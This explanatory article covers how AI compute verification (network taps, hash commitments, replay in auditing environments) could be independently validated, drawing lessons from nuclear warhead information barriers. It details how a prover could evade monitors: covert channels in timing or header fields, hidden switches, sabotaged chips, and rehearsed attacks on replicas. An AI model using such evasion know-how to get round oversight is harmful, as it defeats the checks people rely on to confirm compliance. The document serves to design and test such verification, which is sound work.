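# Can systems for verifying AI compute be independently tested before anyone relies on them?

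## How taps, hashes and logs would show what AI computers are used for

AI compute verification means checking whether the operator of an AI data centre uses its computers as agreed rules require. Compute (computing power) for frontier AI comes from accelerators, specialised chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs, which companies wire together by the thousand into clusters. A cluster can train an AI model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers (the weights) that make it up, or run a finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. An inspector who walks through the building and counts racks cannot tell whether a cluster is doing training or inference, or which model is running.

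In the past few years, researchers have proposed equipment that could show what AI computers are used for. Devices on the data cables would copy the traffic, and the inspecting party would receive a short mathematical fingerprint of each piece. That party could later pick some fingerprints at random and have the underlying work rerun to check whether the result matches the record. So far, most of these systems exist only as papers, components or small pilots.

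### Who would want to check, and what

The main case is an agreement between rival states. A government that holds back its own AI development while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than with no agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, because the two sides cannot reach a deal they would both welcome if neither can see whether the other keeps it. They cite as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the options. US Vice President Vance raised a similar worry in a May 2025 interview cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not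 pause too.

Companies could also use verification. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a reliable check on what exported chips do could replace some of these blanket bans and let American firms sell more.

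Baker and colleagues borrow the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover runs the monitored data centre and claims to follow the rules. It may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier checks the prover's claims, and may be a government body or a third party. Under a treaty between equals, each state would be both prover and verifier.

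A prover might claim that "this cluster ran only inference", which would matter under an agreement to stop or slow the training of stronger models. It might also claim that "only approved models were served", which would matter if models had to pass safety tests before deployment. Testing the company's public chatbot would verify neither claim. Baker and colleagues observe that such a test misses every non-public use, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and behave well for the occasion. A total of all the operations performed would also be insufficient, because it wouldn't show which model performed them or for what purpose. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya (2026) therefore asks for evidence that identifies every forward pass (each run of an input through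 a model).

Baker and colleagues split verification into four parts. The verifier has to establish that the declared work ran as declared, that it complied with the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Taps and replay help with the first three parts but not with ruling out hidden data centres.

The same report describes six layers of verification, each a largely separate way to do all of the verification: security features built into AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Engineers could add some versions of network taps to existing hardware, but a verifier using taps has to infer from outside the chips what they did. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research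 on them has made substantial progress.

### One request, from tap to verdict

Cankaya's June 2026 working paper follows a single inference request through a complete system, which is the easiest way to see what each part is for. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya invites corrections. Much of the equipment it describes has not been built yet.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, over the cable that links the pod to the outside. The accelerators compute the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and send it back over the same cable. A device on that cable, called a *network tap*, copies all the traffic passing along it. The copy includes the request and the answer, along with other customers' traffic, administrators' logins and files entering or leaving the pod, and the tap doesn't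 mark which traffic belongs to the contract request.

At this step, the verifier supplies the tap because it relies on the tap to work as specified. It also relies on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the tap. The arrangement is riskier for the prover, because a device supplied by a rival handles its business secrets in readable form.

The tap then hashes what it has copied. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello world" into a 64-character string that begins b94d27b9. It turns "Hello World" into a string that begins a591a6d4 and has no visible connection to the first. Anyone who has the text can quickly recompute its string. But nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string, or to recover a text from its string if the text is too long and varied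 to guess. A hash can therefore serve as a *commitment*, which fixes what data the tap recorded without revealing the data. Neither side has to trust the other for this, because the mathematics is public.

The verifier's tap hashes packets in groups, regardless of where files begin and end, and sends the hashes to the verifier over a dedicated optical fibre. It attaches no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry hidden information, so the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. A splitter on the fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal, and the prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the two sets of hashes match, the tap has sent nothing else. The prover therefore does not need to trust the tap if it can trust the splitter and its own computers.

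The prover keeps the plaintext. It must be able to produce an exact copy of the original data behind each hash, called the *preimage*, because an almost perfect copy gives a completely different hash. Operators do not normally store packet headers, the addressing information wrapped around each piece of data, so a tap that hashed the headers would commit the prover to data it no longer has. Cankaya and colleagues have their device hash only the packets' contents.

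The verifier cannot tell from a hash what kind of data it covers, which might be part of a chat reply or a slice of a file download. The prover therefore writes a *manifest*, a record of which hashes correspond to which pieces of work. An entry might record that the traffic between two given times contains the answer to a request about a contract. The prover may keep a detailed version private and give the verifier one with only broad labels. The verifier doesn't assume the manifest is accurate and uses its labels only to decide what to ask about.

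The *challenge* comes days or months later. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and demands their preimages, sending the request over a one-way optical link that the prover monitors for any signal in the wrong direction. The prover hands over the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical details needed for a rerun. Because the prover cannot know which records will be picked, the verifier only has to check a sample. A few thousand checks can put an upper limit on the share of false records, however much traffic there was.

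The plaintext stays in the building and goes into an *auditing environment*. In Cankaya's preferred version, this consists of at least three small clusters inside the prover's data centre, all cut off from outside networks. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. Each cluster receives the same inputs, reassembles the packets into the original request and answer, and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.

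The next step is *replay*, in which each cluster runs the declared model on the customer's request again. If this produces the same summary of the contract, that is strong evidence that the declared model wrote the original. The verifier relies on its own cluster, and the prover relies on the isolation of the room. Rounding errors can make two runs differ even when the prover is honest, so the prover has to log the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the chips handled together). How exact a replay can be under those conditions has to be measured.

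Software in the auditing environment then checks whether the reconstructed work was training or inference, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether an approved model was put to a forbidden use. Comparing a model with a list is mechanical, but recognising a forbidden use takes judgement. Cankaya considers giving that task to AI "inspector agents", whose resistance to manipulation the paper treats as an open research question. The verifier can also use newer software to hold the prover to its old records, since the hashes stay valid for as long as both parties keep them.

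Finally, the clusters compare their results, and a result leaves the room only if they match. That result is designed to contain little information. If nothing looks wrong, the verifier might get back only the hashes it asked about; otherwise it gets the hashes of the suspicious data. This message also passes through a splitter, so both sides receive identical copies.

The trace can end early in three ways. If a preimage is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the replay does not reproduce the recorded output, the prover may have lied about the work or logged a setting wrongly, or equipment may have failed. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict is released and an investigation begins. Even a withheld verdict leaks a little information, because a device that fails on purpose conveys one bit each time, and the parties would have to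 agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

The second kind of failure is more troublesome because, as Cankaya points out, a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error by the screening software. Treating every mismatch as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but excusing them all will let a cheat pass off violations as faults. The paper therefore makes the scheme conditional on testing beforehand to learn what false alarms typically look like and what causes them.

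### Taps at the edge and taps inside

The tap in this trace sits between a group of chips and everything else. Network engineers call traffic across the data centre's outer boundary "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside it "east-west". The two differ enormously in volume and in what they reveal. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, compares the options. Its costs are estimates on paper, given as shares of the monitored data centre's cost.

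| Where the tap sits | What crosses it | How much it could record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers, administrators' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Training data, model weights, saved checkpoints | Plausibly everything, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Between the chips themselves | Intermediate results of the computation | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

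The edge figure is so low because text takes up little bandwidth. The note takes a unit of 256 GPUs that produces about 385,000 tokens a second. The usual streaming format sends each token in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the unit's output is roughly 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. A site with 200,000 GPUs would then send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya allows for a hundred times that amount and still puts the tap hardware at only $885,000, against about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The factor of a hundred is the weak point in the estimate, since Cankaya lists what traffic actually crosses a data centre's edge among the open questions.

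With an edge tap, the verifier can test the example claim "Only approved models were served" by replaying a sample of the answers. No single replay can establish the other example claim, "This cluster ran only inference", because it is a claim that something did not happen. The verifier instead has to show that practically everything that left the cluster can be derived from the requests that went in. A secret training run would produce a large file of weights. To use those weights elsewhere, the prover would have to send the file out through a tapped cable, and no honest manifest entry could account for it. Cankaya and colleagues' edge device is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster, and they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself. A hidden job whose useful result is very small would need other checks, such as taps inside the cluster.

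Internal taps are closer to the computation, and monitoring training may require them unless the boundary encloses the whole cluster used for a run. Google's pods can exceed 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya notes that taps placed only between such pods could miss an entire frontier training run. Tapping connections within a rack is harder because chips there often communicate over copper, and splitters made for glass fibre don't work on copper. It would require help from the company that makes the switches or signal boosters.

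The sources disagree somewhat on the value of edge taps. Baker and colleagues regard taps that intercept all communication between chips as the strongest, though these would require redesigning hardware close to the chip. They see more distant taps "perhaps" as a supplement to rerunning declared work. Cankaya starts with taps at the edge and adds internal ones as a further defence. Cankaya's design also depends on rerunning declared work, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ on how much it matters if undeclared work takes place but its results cannot leave the building, which depends on how tightly someone can seal the building.

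### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Earlier proposals placed the recomputation in a facility that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes rerunning part of the declared work in a "mutually trusted data center" and says the infrastructure for this would be hard to put in place. Harack and colleagues likewise base one of their schemes on a data centre that both states have verified.

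The obstacle is that sabotaged chips are hard to detect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout, so even an electron microscope has little chance of finding the change. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

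The 2026 designs avoid this problem by having both sides trust passive optical splitters instead of chips. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no logic and no power supply. Each side can examine it under a microscope, or remove one at random and take it to a laboratory. The splitter gives the other side an identical copy of everything a distrusted device sends out, which that side can check against its own calculation.

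A splitter copies the light itself, so a hostile device might hide a message in the light's timing or in some property that the receiver does not measure. To guard against this, the prover's equipment converts the optical signal into an electrical one and back, then releases it on a regular schedule, before any hash reaches the verifier. That equipment might alter the hashes, so a second splitter after the conversion returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks the copy against what it sent.

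The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge applies the same idea to the traffic. The sender can fill some packet header fields as it likes, so it could hide information in them. An "active warden" in the device overwrites these fields with random values. If either party chose the values alone, it could use them to send hidden information, so the two parties generate them jointly. Each commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the numbers, so neither party can control the result. Each can also check through a splitter that the warden uses the right value.

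The problem is larger in the auditing environment, because rerunning an AI model takes powerful, complicated chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes splitting the work between two machines. A small, simple computer that one party trusts sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine but withholds the output that the prover claimed. The fast machine can't copy that output, so it has to do the calculation to pass. The simple computer then compares the two outputs.

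Each party still needs a few small devices it can trust. Cankaya considers any chip that the relying party has not made and assembled domestically untrustworthy, even after inspection. By that standard, a state without chip factories would have no trustworthy chips of its own.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another, related design, in which the verifier's device commits to encrypted traffic. The prover must then show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less other information the outputs can carry.

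### What the chain assumes

Cankaya and colleagues write of their edge device that "empirical validation of the setup is still required", and the MIRI system as a whole depends on conditions that reach well beyond the taps:

- The verifier knows of every data centre that matters. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of the working paper, objected that the scheme fails if a government can build secret ones; Cankaya agreed and left the problem, with the tracking of chips, out of scope.
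- The prover can communicate with the monitored machines only through tapped cables. Radio, sound, power lines and other side channels (paths by which information could leave other than through the monitored link) carry too little to be useful.
- Technicians installed the taps correctly, and guards, cameras and surprise inspections keep anyone from altering them afterwards.
- Both parties can inspect the splitters and one-way links well enough to be sure that they contain no hidden electronics.
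- Each party has at least some simple devices that it can trust, and the clusters in the auditing environment do not share a flaw that would defeat all of them at once.
- The hash function holds, so that nobody can find substitute data for a commitment.
- The prover stores the exact data, or can reproduce them bit for bit, for as long as the agreement requires.
- Almost all traffic leaving the machines can be recomputed from what went in and from the prover's logs.
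- The auditing environment leaks practically nothing to the verifier. Cankaya's standard is stricter here than for the prover's servers, because the room holds model weights and customer data and even a few bits could matter.
- A prover that cheats wants to stay hidden. The system deters by the risk of exposure, and would not stop a state that no longer minded being caught.
- The parties have agreed beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, and the investigation can tell a fault from a violation.

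## What it means to validate a verification system

Engineers could check several of these assumptions by building a tap, running real traffic through it, counting what it misses, and inviting skilled people to get data past it. *Validation* means testing whether a verification system does what its users would rely on it to do, against a stated adversary and under stated conditions. In verification, by contrast, a verifier uses the finished system to check a prover. Validation is *independent* if someone other than the designer controls how the tests are planned, conducted and published.

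Arms control specialists have faced a similar task since the late 1980s with devices that must confirm an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design to the inspector. Their record is probably the closest guide to what validating an AI compute monitor would involve.

### Claim, adversary and conditions

To test a verification system, testers have to specify the claim the system is meant to support, the adversary who may try to defeat it, and the conditions in which it will run. A statement like "the tap works" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these.

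Suppose a laboratory spends a month testing a tap that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a pod. The claim being tested is "only approved models were served". The adversary is a company that might substitute another model but would not tamper with the equipment. The conditions are 256 GPUs, ordinary chat traffic and guards on the door. The testers secretly swap the model for a known share of requests, and the verifier catches the swaps as often as the designers promised. That result would be useful, but it would no longer apply if the claim, the adversary or the conditions changed.

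If the claim becomes "this cluster ran only inference", the verifier has to account for nearly everything that left the pod, but the laboratory test covered only chat replies. The product of a hidden training run might leave through backups or administrators' sessions, which hardly mattered for the earlier claim. The testers would have to start again and measure how much of all the traffic the tap records and how much of it they can explain by replay.

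The original claim would need a different test if the adversary changed. Cankaya assumes that the prover is, at worst, a government acting together with all its domestic companies. Such a prover could build a copy of the installation, rehearse attacks on it in secret, and use only those that had proved reliable. The imagined test, in which a company's engineers play the adversary for a month, reveals little about whether the system would withstand those attacks. It also doesn't check for leaks, which matter if the verifier hopes to use the tap to steal model weights.

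A verification system's test results hold only under certain operating conditions. Cankaya's design depends on continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the tap's cabling, and everyone who enters the building and the devices they touch. Without this monitoring, the laboratory result no longer applies, even if the tap is unchanged. Smaller changes could also invalidate the result, for example if the tap drops packets under heavier traffic or honest replays fail more often after a software update.

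The choice of adversary also determines how good the system has to be. Cankaya uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's model of a *covert adversary*, a party that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. It is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret training run, any detection probability above 10% should deter it. A validation study can measure the probability, but the loss and the gain are political estimates. Cankaya leaves open how much covert activity would be enough to matter.

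### What other kinds of evidence leave open

Before anyone has validated a system, its designers usually offer other evidence, such as a design review, in which experts read the plans and look for contradictions and missing parts. Cankaya published the working paper partly to get this kind of criticism "on the drawing board", before attacks in the laboratory. But reviewers can't tell from the plans whether the factory built what the drawings show, or whether a room designed to block radio signals does so.

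A security proof is more rigorous but narrower. It shows that an adversary with specified powers cannot do a specified thing if certain assumptions hold, such as that nobody can find two texts with the same hash. It does not show that every cable passes through the tap. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, argues that assurance depends in the end on whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system.

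A builder's demonstration shows that a device can work in circumstances the builder chose. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe a good one. They built a warhead-checking device around an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, and compared each object's gamma radiation with a stored template. The device sorts the radiation into twelve energy bins and computes

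χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A large value means that the object doesn't match. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the two sets of values were clearly distinct. So a one-megahertz processor is fast enough for the job. But the builders picked the sources and set the pass mark arbitrarily, and nobody tried to deceive the machine.

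Component benchmarks measure the performance of a single part, such as how many gigabits per second a network tap can hash without losing packets. Each part must be fast enough for the system to work, but a system whose parts all pass can still fail at the connections between them. Benchmarks also assume that a part behaves the same way in use as in the test. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that performance testing will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results afterwards.

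A certificate records that a laboratory examined one version of a product against one standard at one time. That helps a buyer whose needs the standard covers, but the standard may not cover the verifier's claim. Certificates also go out of date. A later chapter of Anderson's book, *Assurance and Sustainability*, calls it quaint to think a device secure because someone paid an evaluation laboratory $100,000 to test it five years ago. Makers now patch connected devices continually, and each patch produces a version the laboratory has not tested.

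A validation study can use all of this material. A proof, for instance, lists the assumptions that the testers should attack.

### How much evidence each use needs

*Reliance* means basing a decision on a system's output. The amount of evidence it requires depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on who has a reason to cause one.

| Use | What rests on the output | Likely adversary | What the evidence has to show |
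|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Whether to keep developing the system | Invited testers, if anyone | It runs on real traffic without disrupting the site, and engineers can count its errors |
| Company's voluntary claim | Customers' and the public's belief in a statement | The company itself | Outsiders have measured error rates for that exact statement |
| Domestic rule | Licences and fines | A company, but not its government | Results agree across many sites, and the false alarm rate is low enough to justify a penalty |
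| Treaty between rivals | A state's decision to limit its own AI | A state on either side of the tap | Both sides have attacked the system, tested it for leaks and agreed how to investigate a mismatch |

A domestic regulator can accept a weaker verification system than a treaty partner can. The regulator can demand records, question staff and seize equipment, so it may only need the system to indicate where to look. A company that is wrongly flagged can also appeal. Rival states may have no court that both accept, and a state that wrongly believes the other is complying may fall behind before it finds out. Rivals can reduce this risk by testing the equipment together first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

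Nuclear treaties have matched the evidence required to the intended use in this way. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, inspectors could take only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that certain objects on delivery systems were *not* nuclear. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), the checks on the neutron counters were also limited, but checks are likely to be much stricter if a future treaty calls for measuring the warheads themselves. In *Authentication Assurance Level Application to the Inventory Sampling Measurement System* (2001), DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues tried to formalise the idea for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They applied a scale of assurance levels adapted from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

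Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Pilots and voluntary claims need not wait that long, and they would provide measurements of traffic, storage and false alarms that a treaty system will need. But years of clean results from a cooperative company would not show that the system can withstand a hostile state.

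### Two parties, one device

In warhead inspections, the *host* owns the warhead and the *inspector* checks it, so they correspond to the prover and the verifier. Each needs its own assurance about the measuring device. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, give the standard terms. *Authentication* is how the inspector gains confidence that the device's report reflects the true state of the object. *Certification* is how the host makes sure that the device will not release sensitive information. In other accounts the host also checks that the device is safe to use near a weapon. (Certification in this sense is a process that the host carries out, not a certificate from a laboratory.)

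With a network tap, authentication would show that the hashes match the traffic that passed. Certification would show that only the hashes get out and that the tap can't disrupt the data centre.

One test programme has to serve both the prover and the verifier, because either can veto the device and each party's results hold only for the version it tested. If the prover finds a leak and the makers change the firmware to close it, the verifier's earlier tests don't cover the new version.

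The two parties want much the same design, and neither will accept a "black box" from the other. MacArthur and colleagues listed principles for each party, including simplicity, few functions, complete documentation and parts that anyone can inspect, and the lists largely overlap.

The host and the inspector both want to be the last to examine the device in private before it goes into use. The host may examine it intrusively and without the inspector present, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* describes as a prime opportunity for tampering. After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the device home and open it, but the host won't release equipment that has handled secrets.

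Trial runs are also hard to carry out. The usual way to test an instrument is to have it measure a sample without giving it the sample's properties in advance. For a warhead monitor, the sample would be several kilograms of weapons material inside the host's building, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could insert it without the host knowing which sample it was. A verifier who wanted to plant a forbidden request in a data centre's traffic would face the same difficulty, because the prover runs the building.

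In the proposed solution, the parties design the inspection device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where inspectors can take it apart. Both parties then run trials on the copy chosen for the inspection before using it.

Random selection limits the risk of undetected tampering but doesn't remove it. Suppose the host has tampered with five of ten copies, and one copy is chosen at random for use and another for the inspector to take home to a laboratory. The host succeeds if the copy in use is altered and the one in the laboratory is clean, which happens with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. No other number of altered copies gives the host better odds. If the inspector takes four copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 11%. These odds assume that the laboratory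 can recognise an altered copy and that somebody guards every copy throughout. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practical side of random selection "is not well understood".

They also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. Cankaya's design for AI compute has to cover the case where one is not. Its optical splitters make the prover's side of the problem easier, but the verifier still has to establish that the tap captured all the traffic.

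### What happened with warhead monitors

An *information barrier* is a device that measures a secret object and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. The auditing environment in an AI verification system would do much the same with model weights and customer data. Several teams have built information barriers.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began work on one of the earliest information barrier systems, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. It used a high-resolution germanium detector and custom software with no general-purpose operating system. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET checked warheads and their components in exercises and demonstrations for the US Departments of Energy and Defense. CIVET was therefore used on relevant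 objects, but in exercises run by the government that owned them.

Sandia National Laboratories built TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two small computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret radiation data, and the "black" one communicates with the operator. During a measurement, the red computer can send the black one only whole-number codes for preset messages. The host supplies the equipment because protecting the secrets took priority. To check the firmware, the inspector enters a key, and the device returns a hash that must match the one from a trusted copy. A scan of the case reveals any drilled holes, and the crystal pattern in its welds serves as a fingerprint.

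The outside reviewers came from the same government as the developers. Sandia tested a related system, TRADS, at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in 1999. In 2000, specialists from other US laboratories and agencies evaluated how well an inspector could authenticate it. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) concluded that the two systems met the needs of both host and inspector.

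Sandia's own engineers later found more to fix. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the first TRIS, the unit that processed the detector's signal sat outside the protected case, though Seager and colleagues had already planned to move it. A programmable chip inside the case also held data that the firmware check did not cover, so a device could have passed the hash comparison without being fully checked. The new version corrected both faults. The latest version, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, again includes changes to make authentication and certification easier.

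The UK–Norway Initiative went furthest towards joint validation. From 2007, the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, designed an information barrier together. It checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes in a sample is above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two countries tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, present. They then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 against internationally recognised plutonium standards, which let them estimate false positives and false negatives for a laboratory setting. They also wrote the software in both a high-level and a low-level language to find out which was easier to authenticate.

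Even so, the two governments call the device "a research tool" and acknowledge that several factors would make it hard to use in the field. The results did not show how to interpret a reading from an unknown object in a working weapons facility. Conditions at a British weapons site had already limited what inspectors could establish in a 2010 exercise. The British hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how well their seals and radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors also learned too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and they never found a suitable inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the risks an authentication process must address depend on the inspection procedures and cannot be determined separately from them.

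Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system by 2019. To succeed, a system would need a host willing to let it measure secret objects and an inspector with high confidence in the result, and no project had achieved both at once. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. The tests were still useful, because the Dounreay measurements led to a better analysis and work on TRIS uncovered a gap in its firmware check.

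### The limit on proving absence

Specialists in warhead verification have said for years that there is no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of hidden faults. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls it "exceedingly difficult" to show that an electronic or software barrier has no hidden backdoors, and adds that this "may never be satisfactorily proven". Kütt and Glaser report the same difficulty from the prototypes they reviewed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (May 2026) states that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. AI accelerators and the fast network chips in a tap have far smaller features.

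Testing can still bound the rate of faults that appear at random. If a system catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen violations of some kind, its miss rate for that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That calculation fails for a fault that only a specific signal triggers. Suppose a chip misbehaves only after receiving one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a million numbers a second would need, on average, almost 300,000 years to find it, and every test before then would find nothing wrong.

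Testing can also prove that a device has a fault, since a single demonstrated leak is enough. But a failed search shows only that the testers didn't find a leak with the time and access they had. A report that no one broke the system therefore means little unless it states who tried, for how long, and whether they had the design files.

One way to narrow the gap is to use simpler hardware, which leaves less to inspect. The processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead inspection device has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit from photographs. It also dates from the 1970s, so its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. But a network tap must keep up with a data centre's traffic, and home-computer chips of that era are too slow to do so.

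Most designs for verifying AI compute instead try to make a bad device harmless. In the auditing environment, for example, the clusters have to agree before a verdict is released. Testers therefore don't need to prove that each machine is clean, which nobody can do. They can replace one machine with another that they have sabotaged, and record whether the others detect it. This test would still miss a flaw that all the machines share, unless the testers had thought to plant that flaw too.

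## The argument for testing first, and the objections to it

Tests cannot show that a verification system has no hidden faults, and they take time and money. A government might therefore ask why it shouldn't install the best available design and correct the faults as they appear. The argument for testing first has four premises:

1. The designs depend on empirical assumptions that their own designers call untested.
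2. A failure that nobody notices gives false assurance, and a false alarm can wreck an agreement.
3. Outsiders find faults that designers miss.
4. Faults cost more to repair once the equipment is in place, and an adversary can study copies of it in private.

If these are true, the systems should be independently tested before anyone relies on them. The tests can come after installation, since a company can run taps for years before anyone bases a decision on the output.

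### How far the premises hold

The designers largely concede that their assumptions are untested. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". One of their open problems is how to use the traffic between chips to establish that a cluster ran only the declared work. Cankaya adds that nobody has built an active warden in fixed circuits, and engineers still have to show that passive splitters work on the fastest internal links under realistic conditions. How to install the taps securely and power them is also an open question.

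A designer could answer that the parts are already in use elsewhere. As Cankaya points out, the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic, and roughly 100 US service providers use one company's probe for lawful interception. These installations show that taps can work on busy commercial networks. But Deutsche Börse has no reason to defeat its own taps, so its experience doesn't show whether they would withstand a prover that tried to.

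A state that receives false assurance may fall behind without knowing it. False alarms are noticed, but there could be many of them. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened three million a day and wrongly flagged one honest workload in a million, it would raise three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year, and a real violation could easily be missed among them. An error rate that seems excellent in laboratory tests may therefore be too high for the system to be useful in practice. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

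Commercial security hardware provides some support for the claim about outsiders. In 2025, outside researchers broke the protections of confidential-computing hardware, which chipmakers sell as a way to keep data secret even from whoever operates the machine. But insiders find faults too, as Sandia's own engineers did when they reported the gap in the firmware check of their warhead monitor. The safer claim is that designers miss faults and that people with no stake in the design find some of them.

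Some parts of the system are harder to repair than others. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. Cankaya wants taps whose logic nobody can reprogram, because they give attackers less to exploit. Fixing a fault in that logic, however, may require a new tap. The auditing environment is programmable, so engineers can correct its software and run it again on old records. But if a tap drops packets for a year, no later software can recover the missing evidence. The case for testing before installation is therefore strongest for the equipment that captures evidence.

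Private study also favours the prover, because the verifier learns nothing from the attacks the prover tries on a replica and discards. If the parties invite skilled attackers to test the system first, the verifier gains some of that knowledge.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union tested a verification method together in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The dispute that led to this experiment shows the risk of relying on an uncalibrated instrument.

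The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. In 1976 both said that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion inside the other's territory. Seismologists estimate the yield Y from the magnitude m of the seismic waves, using a formula of the form

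m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock under the test site. An explosion at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produces stronger waves at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada value of a to Soviet tests would overestimate them. With b at about 0.75, an error of 0.3 in a multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation of 250. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

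The administration wanted a more direct method called CORRTEX. A crew lowers a cable into a hole near the explosive, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Instruments record how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock and, from that, the yield. The method required foreign crews to work close to a nuclear device, and the Soviet government preferred seismic measurement.

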